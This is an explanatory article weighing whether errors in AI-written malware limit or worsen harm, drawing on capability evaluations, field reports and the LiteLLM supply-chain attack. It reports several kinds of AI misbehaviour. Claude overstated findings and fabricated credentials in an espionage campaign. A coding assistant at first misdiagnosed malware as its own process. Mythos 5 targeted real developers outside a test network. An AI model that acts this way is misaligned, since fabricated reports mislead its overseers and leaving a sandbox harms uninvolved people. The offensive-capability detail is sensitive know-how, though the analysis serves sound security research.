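# Does unreliable AI-written code reduce or amplify harm in offensive use?

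## What counts as unreliable attack code, and what its harm is compared with

Malware is software that people write to harm, spy on or take over computers without the owners' consent. The term covers viruses, spyware and much else, as Mercer and Watson (2024) explain in a briefing paper for the Alan Turing Institute. Some malware authors now have a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, write part or all of their code. That code often contains errors, and security researchers disagree about whether the errors protect the public by making attacks fail or make attacks less predictable and more destructive.

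### The case that bugs protect people

An attack requires many steps to succeed in a row, and an error in any of them can end it. The people who most need a model's help are also the least able to spot its mistakes. If both points hold, AI-written code mostly fails for the attackers it was expected to help.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, tried writing malware with AI twice, once using all his experience and once as if he were a complete beginner. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), written for the security firm Expel, quotes him as saying of the beginner's attempt, "You tend to get malware that just doesn't work." An attacker of middling skill did only somewhat better. Models tend toward the most common methods, and those are the attacks that antivirus software detects best.

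DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) drew on a June 2023 experiment in which people with different amounts of hacking experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. DFRLab found that AI seemed to help novices get to working code faster, but also gave them output they were poorly equipped to check. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but novices can't check the output because they lack experience, and a better model doesn't change that.

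Beginners may also already have better tools than AI-written code. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and found that low-skill actors get little out of "vibe coding" (describing a program to a model in plain language and using whatever code it returns) compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate in those communities. The three are university researchers with no security product to sell, and their study is probably the best evidence on this side of the debate.

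*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42 found only 12 of them on customers' machines, where the company's products blocked every one. These figures seem to show that unreliable code reduces harm, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The data from customers' machines end in June 2025. The 405 samples include programs that just had "ChatGPT" in the filename, and the largest group among those never found on a customer's machine consists of demonstrations that nobody aimed at a victim. The 12 blocked samples don't show that bugs in malware protect anyone, because the security products stopped them.

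### The case that bugs make things worse

Most attackers want something short of total destruction. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can sell the means of recovering it. It "is supposed to be reversible", as the security firm Check Point puts it. If the recovery code is faulty, the ransomware becomes a wiper, which is malware that permanently destroys data, on purpose or by mistake. Researchers considered the Sicarii ransomware acutely dangerous because of such a coding error, according to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*.

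The general argument is that a program's limits have to be coded, and that code can fail like any other while the rest of the program works. For example, a worm, which is malware that copies itself between machines without a person's help, may include code to slow its spread or confine it to one network. If that code fails and the copying works, the worm is more harmful than its author intended.

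AI agents strengthen this side. An AI agent is a language model that plans, runs commands, reads the results and tries again with little human direction, so a failed step no longer has to end the attack. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* has an entry on JADEPUFFER, a mid-2026 attack run by an agent that switched to another method when a task failed and left the victim's data unrecoverable. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* covered a research prototype of a worm that runs on easily accessible AI models and learns as it spreads. Nobody, including its author, can fully predict what such a program will do next by reading its code. The prototype shows that such a worm is possible, but it shows little about how often people will encounter one outside a laboratory.

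This view also has a weakness, because it holds only if most of the attack works. A program that crashes at launch destroys nothing, even if its recovery function is broken too. To a large extent, the two sides are considering different errors in different parts of an attack.

### Where an error can sit

Attack code is unreliable when, in some of its runs, it does something other than what the attacker wanted. It can do too little, do too much, or affect the wrong people. Attackers have lower standards than companies that sell software. Malicious code "only needs to function once on a subset of targeted systems", as *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (Roedig, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) observes, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards, so ugly code that does its job is reliable enough.

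Errors in code meant to break into a system mostly spare the victim, though many attackers don't need AI-written code for this step. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 2026 intrusion, investigated by the security firm Huntress, in which the attacker logged in with stolen credentials and then ran a script, apparently AI-written, to map the network. Some malware spreads after the initial break-in, and an error can either confine it to the first machine or remove whatever limited its spread.

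Attack code can also fail in choosing its targets. Malware often has rules about which machines or countries to avoid, and a broken rule can make it skip the intended victim or hit a hospital the attacker did not intend to target. Harm to unintended people or systems is called collateral damage.

The payload is the part of malware that does the intended damage or theft, as distinct from the part that gets in or spreads. A faulty payload may do nothing, or it may destroy data the author meant only to lock. Attackers also try to stay unnoticed, and errors in the code that hides them mostly help defenders, who get a warning they would otherwise have missed. Finally, criminals want to get paid. An extortionist whose recovery tool does not work may lose future income as word gets around, but that does not help a victim who has already lost the data.

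These parts can fail separately. The security company Arctic Wolf describes a worm probably written by the Chinese model DeepSeek. The worm's name implies that it includes a rootkit (a tool for hiding malware deep in a system). Bugs stop the hiding function from working, but the worm still spreads and contains code to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Other samples in the same collection tried to load components that do not exist and stopped before reaching any harmful step. Counting both cases simply as buggy AI-assisted malware gives little information about harm.

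### Less harm than what?

Even if two people know where the error is, they can disagree about whether unreliable code reduced an attack's harm, because they are comparing that harm with different things.

Suppose a man who cannot program wants to extort money from a firm with 100 computers, and he has a model write ransomware for him. The program locks 30 of the machines and crashes on the other 70. Working code would have locked all 100, so the bugs reduced the harm by 70 machines. Without the model he would have locked none, so the model increased the harm by 30. Both comparisons are correct, and anyone who quotes only one can make unreliable AI code seem either to reduce harm or to increase it.

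Comparing the buggy attack with a working version of the same attack isolates the effect of the errors. The errors limit harm if the buggy attack does less harm than the working one would have done, and amplify harm if it does more. An attack that locks fewer machines can still do more harm. Suppose the 30 locked computers are now beyond recovery, while working code would have locked all 100 but left them recoverable for a ransom. The firm might well have preferred the working attack. An error can change both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage follows, and it may raise one while lowering the other.

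Comparing the buggy attack with no attack at all is instead relevant to the AI system's uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the system than without it. In this comparison, all 30 machines count, whatever the quality of the code.

However, comparing the harm with "no attack at all" assumes that the man in the example would not have attacked without the model. If Hughes and colleagues are right about beginners, he might have copied a ready-made tool that worked. In that case, the model's bad code reduced the harm to the firm, and uplift was negative.

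Much of the published argument shifts between these comparisons. Scholes describes AI's effect on malware as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that attacks are now possible for people who once lacked the skill or money, while the best attackers have gained little. That is a claim about uplift, and it conflicts slightly with Hutchins's account of a beginner who gets no working code. Both can be right only if the people AI has helped had a little more skill than a complete beginner.

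Arctic Wolf goes further and argues that AI lets novices who previously could not build working malware do so by trial and error. Its detection rules flagged more than 22,000 files between February 2025 and February 2026, and it could link only 1.4% of them to known groups or targeted attacks. Arctic Wolf's view is hard to reconcile with what Hughes and colleagues found. Arctic Wolf counted files in malware collections, while Hughes and colleagues studied what people in the cybercrime underground tell one another, and neither counted victims. Unit 42 found no sign that about 97% of its own samples had ever reached a customer, which is a good reason not to treat Arctic Wolf's file count as a count of attacks.

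### How anyone knows that a model wrote it

All of these claims depend on someone being able to recognize AI-written code. Analysts almost never see the code being written, so they have to infer whether AI wrote it from the finished program or fragments of it.

Many of the signs analysts look for are stylistic. Arctic Wolf based its rules on tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists and emojis. SC Media reports that the script in the Huntress case printed its results in too many colors, had several fallback methods for the same task and contained a placeholder where a server's name belonged. Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that someone had repeatedly asked a chatbot to fix it. Analysts also notice functions that a program declares but never uses, as if someone had asked for a list of professional features without checking whether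 they ran. Unit 42 counted seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware in six days and thought this pace suggested a model's help.

Text left over from a chatbot's answer is better evidence of AI authorship than coding style is. ReliaQuest, another security firm, makes this point about stray formatting marks that remain when someone pastes a model's answer straight into a file. Arctic Wolf found malicious code containing the citation markers that DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web, and it is hard to explain how they got there unless someone copied DeepSeek's output.

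The stylistic signs (excessive comments, leftover placeholders and half-finished features) are much weaker evidence, because beginners produce all of them without AI. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) gave two possible explanations for an oddity in the ransomware of that name: a model had written the code, or the developers had reused an old code base. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Ransomware accidentally destroys all files larger than 128KB, preventing decryption* kept both explanations but put "likely" in front of them and applied them to the whole program. In the Sicarii case, the security firm Halcyon made only a weak claim, with "moderate confidence" that the developers "may have used" AI tools, which "could have contributed" to the error.

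If analysts treat sloppiness as a sign of AI, the malware they label as AI-written will be sloppy, and a count of its bugs will partly reflect how they labeled it.

Such labeling would have missed VoidLink. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a sophisticated malware framework that the firm at first took for the work of a well-resourced team. Project files that the developer carelessly exposed then showed that a model had written almost all of the code, probably under one person's direction, and that the program had grown to more than 88,000 lines and was working about a week after the start. Check Point Research stresses in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) that nothing revealed the AI's part until that leak, and that capable users leave far fewer traces in open forums. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless authors, and the forum evidence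 of Hughes and colleagues probably does too. AI authorship is confirmed for VoidLink, or as close to confirmed as outsiders can get, but is only inferred for the Huntress script, FunkSec, VECT and Sicarii.

Automatic detectors cannot yet reliably identify AI-written code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested a range of detectors on two million code samples, including AI-written code from 77 models. They judged the detectors' performance "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar kinds of code and on code that mixes human and machine work. The detector in *From Tokens to Files* (2026) does well on whole files, but in code that people wrote before AI assistance became common, it wrongly flagged about 17% of single lines and 9 to 10% of blocks as AI-written.

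Tihanyi and Cherif (2025) report a more encouraging result in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*. Their classifier correctly identified which of twenty models wrote a program 88.5% of the time, and attribution still worked after they stripped out comments and heavily transformed the code. But every program in the test came from one of the twenty models, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier can distinguish AI-written code from human-written code. An analyst with an unfamiliar file would first need to find out whether a model wrote it at all.

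Realistically, attack code has a mix of human and AI authorship. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack, investigated by the security firm Bitdefender in 2026, in which a human operator and an AI agent shared the work. In such an attack, the question of whether AI made a given mistake may have no single answer.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection, which benefit from alarming findings and also from reassuring ones in which their own products stop everything. Honest mistakes are also common. The security firm ESET initially mistook PromptLock, a university prototype of AI-powered ransomware, for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* reports that many announcements of a "first-ever" AI malware turn out to be narrow research demonstrations.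 Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) warns that assessments of ransomware groups often rely on the groups' claims about themselves.

Papers from prominent research institutions can also be wrong. Scholes describes one that listed WannaCry as AI-powered, although that attack took place in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The paper was widely cited, and executives used it to justify security spending before its publisher withdrew it.

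## How often AI-written attack code works

In laboratory tests, researchers know that a model wrote the code. They give the model a task, run the code it produces and count how often it works. They have done this since 2023, but models have improved so fast that most of the counts were out of date within a year. The tasks range from writing a short script to carrying out a complete attack on a simulated company, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which task was tested.

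### Results up to the end of 2025

In 2024 the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, which has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. These results, like those of DFRLab's 2023 experiment with novices, come from models that hardly anyone would choose today.

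Researchers had more success when they started from malware that already worked. In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs. They found that at least 66% of a selected group of variants, from four of the ten programs, still did what the original did. One of the researchers had repaired by hand any code that would not compile (turn into a runnable program), including places where the model had left a placeholder. The 66% is therefore the result of a model working with a skilled person, and the model alone would presumably have done worse.

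Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described five malware families (groups of closely related programs) with new AI features, but it did not test AI-written code. Most of the five call on a language model while they run, and one only carries text meant to mislead AI security tools. People may have written all the rest of the code. Google had seen three of the families in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. One of these was PromptLock, the university prototype that ESET had mistaken for an active threat. The other, PromptFlux, could not compromise a device or network as Google found it, and its author had disabled one of its main AI functions.

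PromptSteal, one of the three in real use, is more relevant to reliability. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. The program asks a model for commands that collect documents and system information, then runs them without checking them, so any wrong command would also run on the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's review does not report how often the commands worked or give a success rate for any of the five families, and it does not describe all five as failures.

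The AI company Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's model Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, which suggests a low success rate. However, it did not explain why the other attempts failed, and some may have been unfinished because Anthropic was banning the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation.

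Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. It claimed to have obtained passwords and other credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so the errors Anthropic describes were less in the code than in Claude's account of what it had achieved. Someone had to check each result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That was a fair description of the models of September 2025, but it no longer fits the best models of late 2026, which have completed whole simulated attacks without human help.

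*The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), by the security company Netskope, reports a small reliability test of scripts written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023. The scripts had to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). A script passed if it ran without crashing and gave the right answer. On widely used virtual machine software, GPT-4's scripts passed 10 times out of 20 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's passed 12 times. On an Amazon cloud desktop, GPT-4's passed 3 times and GPT-3.5 Turbo's passed twice. On a physical computer, both models' scripts passed 18 times.

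A script that can't detect anything still gives the right answer on the physical computer, so the score there mainly shows that the scripts rarely crashed. If they crashed about as rarely in the cloud, most of the failures there came from scripts that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, which an attacker is less likely to notice than a crash.

In Netskope's preliminary test on the cloud desktop, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 runs, compared with 3 for GPT-4. With only 20 runs, GPT-5's true rate could have been anywhere from about 68% to 99%, but even 68% would have been far better than GPT-4. Netskope's conclusion that unreliability was holding this kind of malware back was therefore already out of date.

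### Measurements from 2026

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 malicious programs, each in four parts, and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A second instance of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, and an ordinary script checked the assembled program. In the first set of 100, 79 programs needed no retries. In the second set, which had more demanding instructions, 63 needed none. All the others passed after retries. The figure of 79 may understate the model's first-try success, because some of the apparent failures were probably faulty tests. Of the 45 extra calls to the model in the first set, 26 went to the instance that wrote the tests.

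Hortea and colleagues tested seven much smaller models on a single part of the program, with almost 20,000 attempts in total. Five never produced working code, and the best succeeded in 5.1% of its attempts. But all seven are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much from this result about the larger models that people can also download and run themselves.

An attack takes more than working code, so AISI tests models on whole attacks in simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on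 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, the kind that no model could do a year earlier.

About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April version on The Last Ones. AISI also estimates the longest task, measured by the time an expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the set, each more than eight hours of expert work. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had only an expert's guess at how long most of them would take a person.

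Success rates were much lower for the harder skill of writing exploits, code that uses a particular flaw in software to do something the software's makers did not allow. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours for each of 898 known flaws, with some of the usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. The researchers work for Anthropic and ran both models themselves, but an outside group of universities designed the test.

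The 17% figure also understates Mythos Preview's success rate, because many of the 898 flaws probably can't give an attacker this kind of control. The test's designers estimate that 60 to 70% of them can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Counting only those flaws would raise the success rate to between 25 and 29%.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen such tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly measure writing exploits, and Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported far more flaws than before, but they had also started spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received one minor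 flaw and four false alarms from the model. On a test that counts only complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists success rates of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for its June successor, Mythos 5.

The latest result, from December 1, 2026, surpasses AISI's figures from the spring. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models broke through in all of their completed runs, whereas the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

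AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9 notes that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve runs are also few enough for luck to matter, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time would have a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Even so, results improved in eight months from 3 out of 10 on an easy network to 12 out of 12 on a harder one. Such a large improvement makes it hard to argue that the best models are too error-prone to carry out a long attack.

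People who respond to real attacks describe less dramatic effects. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, said in 2026 that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organizations to redesign their defenses, though AI was making it easier for people to become attackers. In its August report, Unit 42 wrote that malware authors had not yet managed to use AI to get their programs into well-defended networks. This is consistent with Hutchins's imitation of a beginner, which produced malware that didn't work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5, who were mostly defenders, also found that their results depended heavily on people who could direct the model and check its output.

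Some field evidence points the other way. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its February 2026 update that attackers were using AI to develop malware more productively. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder* describes a later case, also reported by Google's researchers, in which hackers used a model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool.

These accounts conflict with the laboratory results mostly because they concern different users. AISI's testers know what to ask for, give the model access to the target network and a very large computing budget, and remove its safeguards. A beginner with a public chatbot has none of these advantages. The laboratory figures are therefore better evidence of what a capable, well-funded attacker could get from a leading model. The practitioners' reports better reflect what most attackers were getting when the reports were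 written.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that usually succeeds at a task may still fail sometimes. If it succeeds on 97% of tries and each try is independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

How reliable attack code needs to be depends on the part of the attack. An attacker who tries 30 organizations with a 10% chance at each has a 96% chance of getting into at least one, so poor code can be good enough for breaking in. Code that keeps an attack away from certain machines needs to be more reliable. If a worm's check for machines it should avoid works 99% of the time, the worm will still infect about ten out of every thousand of them.

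Many published hacking scores reflect the chances of an attacker who needs only one success. According to Epoch AI's notes on the tests, OpenAI counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would pass that test 97% of the time, so such a score is not the chance that a given attack works. AISI instead scores the average single attempt.

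In long attacks, by contrast, small errors add up. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one failure ends the attack, then a success rate of 96.3% per step gives about a 30% chance of finishing (0.963^32). That matches the 3 in 10 attacks completed in April. A rate of 98.4% gives about 60%, which matches the 6 in 10 completed in May. In this simple model, an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks.

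One failure often doesn't end the attack, because an AI agent can read the error message and try again, as the agent in the JADEPUFFER attack did. If each try at a step works with probability p, at least one of k tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of getting through all 32 steps is (1 − (1 − p)^k)^32.

| Chance that a single try at a step works | Attack completed with one try per step | With up to two tries | With up to three tries |
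|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

If each try at a step has a 90% chance of working, the attack almost never succeeds without retries and almost always succeeds with two retries per step. Retries had the same effect on a smaller scale in tests by Hortea and colleagues, where 79% of the programs passed without a retry and all of them passed eventually. Compounding the error rate from a test of single answers over a long attack therefore doesn't show that the attack can't work, because the calculation leaves out retries.

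But the table overstates the attacker's chances. The figures are right only if the agent notices each failure and a second try is as likely to work as the first. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported success when it had failed. And more tries won't help much if a step is beyond the model's ability. AISI's April results hint at this. The seven unfinished runs completed about 18 steps on average, while random failures at a constant rate would have stopped them after about 12. The model may have handled most steps easily and then got stuck on a few hard ones, though seven runs are too few to be sure.

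Retries are also riskier outside the laboratory. The models in AISI's spring tests could make as many attempts as their computing budget allowed and were not penalized for actions that would set off a security alarm. The 96.3% and 98.4% success rates therefore include any successes that took retries. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert someone or close the way in. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt with an exploit, which is why buyers and sellers of exploits care so much about stability. Only the "one try" column applies to a step like that.

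### What the success rates leave out

All of these tests record whether the attack reached its goal. A run that stops after 18 steps gets credit for 18 steps, and the score leaves out any damage it did along the way. In its pass rates, Netskope counts a script that crashed and a script that gave a wrong answer as the same failure. This is a reasonable way to measure a model's skill, and damage to a simulated network harms nobody. But we can't infer from a 30% success rate how much harm the other 70% of attempts would do.

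Attack code that fails to give an attacker control could still do considerable harm. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos 21 recently fixed flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. The model crashed the computer with 18 of them and produced eight working exploits, so at least ten of the flaws led to a crash but no exploit. An attacker who wanted control of the computer would have failed with those ten, but its users would still have lost the use of it, at least until it restarted.

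An agent's actions in a test can have effects that its score does not show. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers outside the simulated network during a 2026 AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs. One developer refused the malicious code it submitted. AISI found no resulting harm, but it then searched about 40,000 records of earlier test runs for similar behavior it had missed.

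## Errors that stop an attack or give it away

Only real attacks can provide evidence of how errors in attack code affect victims. Some errors limit harm by stopping part of an attack. Others cause a problem so obvious that somebody investigates. In the clearest recent example, the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, malware built to steal quietly crashed a programmer's laptop.

### The LiteLLM compromise

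LiteLLM is a free software package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. Programmers install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python code, about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. Datadog Security Labs traces the attack to a campaign by TeamPCP, a group that has also partnered with the makers of the VECT ransomware.

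On March 24, 2026, the attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC. Both searched the victim's computer for passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 also contained an error that made the malware start new copies of itself without limit.

A code editor used by Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, automatically downloaded the malicious LiteLLM release at 10:58 because an old tool on his laptop depended on LiteLLM. According to the timeline in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the laptop was soon running 11,000 processes and barely responding, and he forced it to restart at 11:09. Four minutes later, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to find out what had happened.

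Claude first told McMahon that the activity was "not malware" and attributed it to a runaway process of its own. He didn't believe it and kept asking. At 11:40 Claude found the malicious file inside the LiteLLM package. McMahon confirmed at 11:58 that PyPI was still distributing it, reported it to PyPI and LiteLLM, and published a warning by 12:02, 70 minutes after the upload.

The crash seems to have mattered, because other checks had missed the malware. SafeDep (2026), an automated scanning service, examined version 1.82.8 at 10:53 and at first judged that it was not malware, but later corrected this. Version 1.82.7 had been available for longer, and FutureSearch describes no runaway copying in it. McMahon's first warning covered only 1.82.8. FutureSearch added 1.82.7 at 12:30, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

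Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said on X that careless AI-written code had exposed the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports his argument that the malware could have gone undetected for days or weeks without the bug. McMahon took the same view in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, calling the mistake "sloppy, likely vibe-coded".

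McMahon's only evidence that a model wrote this code is the sloppiness of the mistake, which is a weak sign of AI authorship. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) blamed "a sloppy hacker". The case is good evidence that an error in attack code can expose an attack, but it may have no bearing on AI-written code in particular.

### How much harm the crash prevented

Accounts differ on how long the poisoned versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI, which removed the files, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. The two shorter estimates are almost certainly wrong, because McMahon could still download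 the malware at 11:58, half an hour after FutureSearch's 46-minute window would have ended.

Downloading version 1.82.7 did no harm unless a program loaded one particular part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 was worse because its malware ran whenever Python started. FutureSearch counted 23,142 installations of 1.82.8 with Python's standard installation tool during the 46-minute window, and the malware ran during every one of them. Many people got LiteLLM without asking for it, because another package they installed depended on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them would have accepted a poisoned version.

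The malware looked for server login keys, passwords for databases and cloud services, cryptocurrency wallets and records of typed commands. Much of this material did reach the attackers. The security firm Hudson Rock obtained 153 gigabytes of stolen data and linked 118,829 records from automated software-building systems to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon, Samsung and Cisco, according to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026).

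These numbers call for caution because Hudson Rock sells access to the data, and a record from a company's system does not show that anyone used it against the company. Another security firm, CloudSEK, reached a similar total of more than 2,500 organizations from about 434,000 files, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that this is not a count of victims. Some of the files may also come from other parts of the campaign, such as the Trivy compromise.

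At least one company, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, has acknowledged a breach that may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM compromise, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

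At 11:07 the malware began installing a backdoor on McMahon's laptop that would have let the attackers return later. The error led to a forced restart, which interrupted the installation and left an empty file. But the malware may already have sent his credentials, so he had to treat all of them as stolen. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

Everyone else benefited because PyPI removed the malware sooner. PyPI's figures work out to about 780 downloads a minute. At that rate, another day would have added about 1.1 million downloads, and another week nearly 8 million. The harm would have grown more slowly than the download count, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but it could still have been many times larger.

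However, this assumes that nobody else would have noticed for a day or a week. Two similar attacks give some idea of how long discovery might otherwise have taken. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign poisoned telnyx, a package for telephone services. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how someone used different stolen credentials to publish another malicious version of LiteLLM in October 2026.

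| Poisoned package | Time until someone noticed | Time until removal from PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | about 1 hour 20 minutes | about 1 hour 45 minutes |

PyPI's account doesn't suggest that a crash gave away the telnyx malware, yet a user took only 26 minutes longer to report it than in the LiteLLM case. If the March version of LiteLLM had stayed available as long as telnyx did, people would have downloaded it about 55,000 more times. Avoiding those downloads is a real reduction in harm, but a far smaller one than avoiding the millions implied by Karpathy's "days or weeks". The October attack was discovered about as quickly as the one in March, so the bug may even have made no difference.

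But the comparison probably understates the bug's value. By the time of the telnyx attack, PyPI and security researchers were looking for this kind of malware, and LiteLLM's developers had even more reason to be alert in October. A bug may also have helped expose either of the later attacks. In March the warning came from a crash, while the scanner and the AI assistant were both wrong at first. The crash probably saved hours, perhaps longer, but nobody knows exactly how much time.

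Exposing the attack also didn't stop the harm immediately. By 13:03 hundreds of bots had flooded the public discussion of it on LiteLLM's project page, and the owner's account, which the attackers had probably taken over, had closed the discussion. Even after the package was removed, the stolen credentials worked until their owners changed them, so a victim who never heard about the attack remained at risk.

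An error is also more likely to expose an attack that has more victims. Suppose one in 10,000 installations leads somebody to find the cause of a crash. With 23,142 installations, the chance that at least one person finds it is about 90%. If an attacker uses the same malware on 30 computers, the chance is about 0.3%. An error that exposes a widespread attack within hours might therefore never expose a small, targeted one. To expose an attack on a single target, a failure has to be much more conspicuous, like the one that shut down a petrochemical plant in 2017.

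### Errors in attacks on Kyiv, a petrochemical plant and the NHS

People wrote the code in three well-known cases, years before language models could have helped. These cases show what errors can do in more dangerous attacks, but not whether AI makes such errors more or less common.

In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders put malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous, so tampering with them could endanger workers' lives. A fault in the attack made the controllers shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Mandiant, the security company that first described the malware publicly, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage.

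The plant lost production, and its operator had to deal with a long-running intrusion. The error may have prevented an explosion or a release of toxic gas, but nobody has shown that the attackers had decided to cause either. It did not hurt workers mainly because the controllers were designed to stop the plant safely when something went wrong. The same mistake in a system that cannot stop safely, such as life-support equipment, could have injured people.

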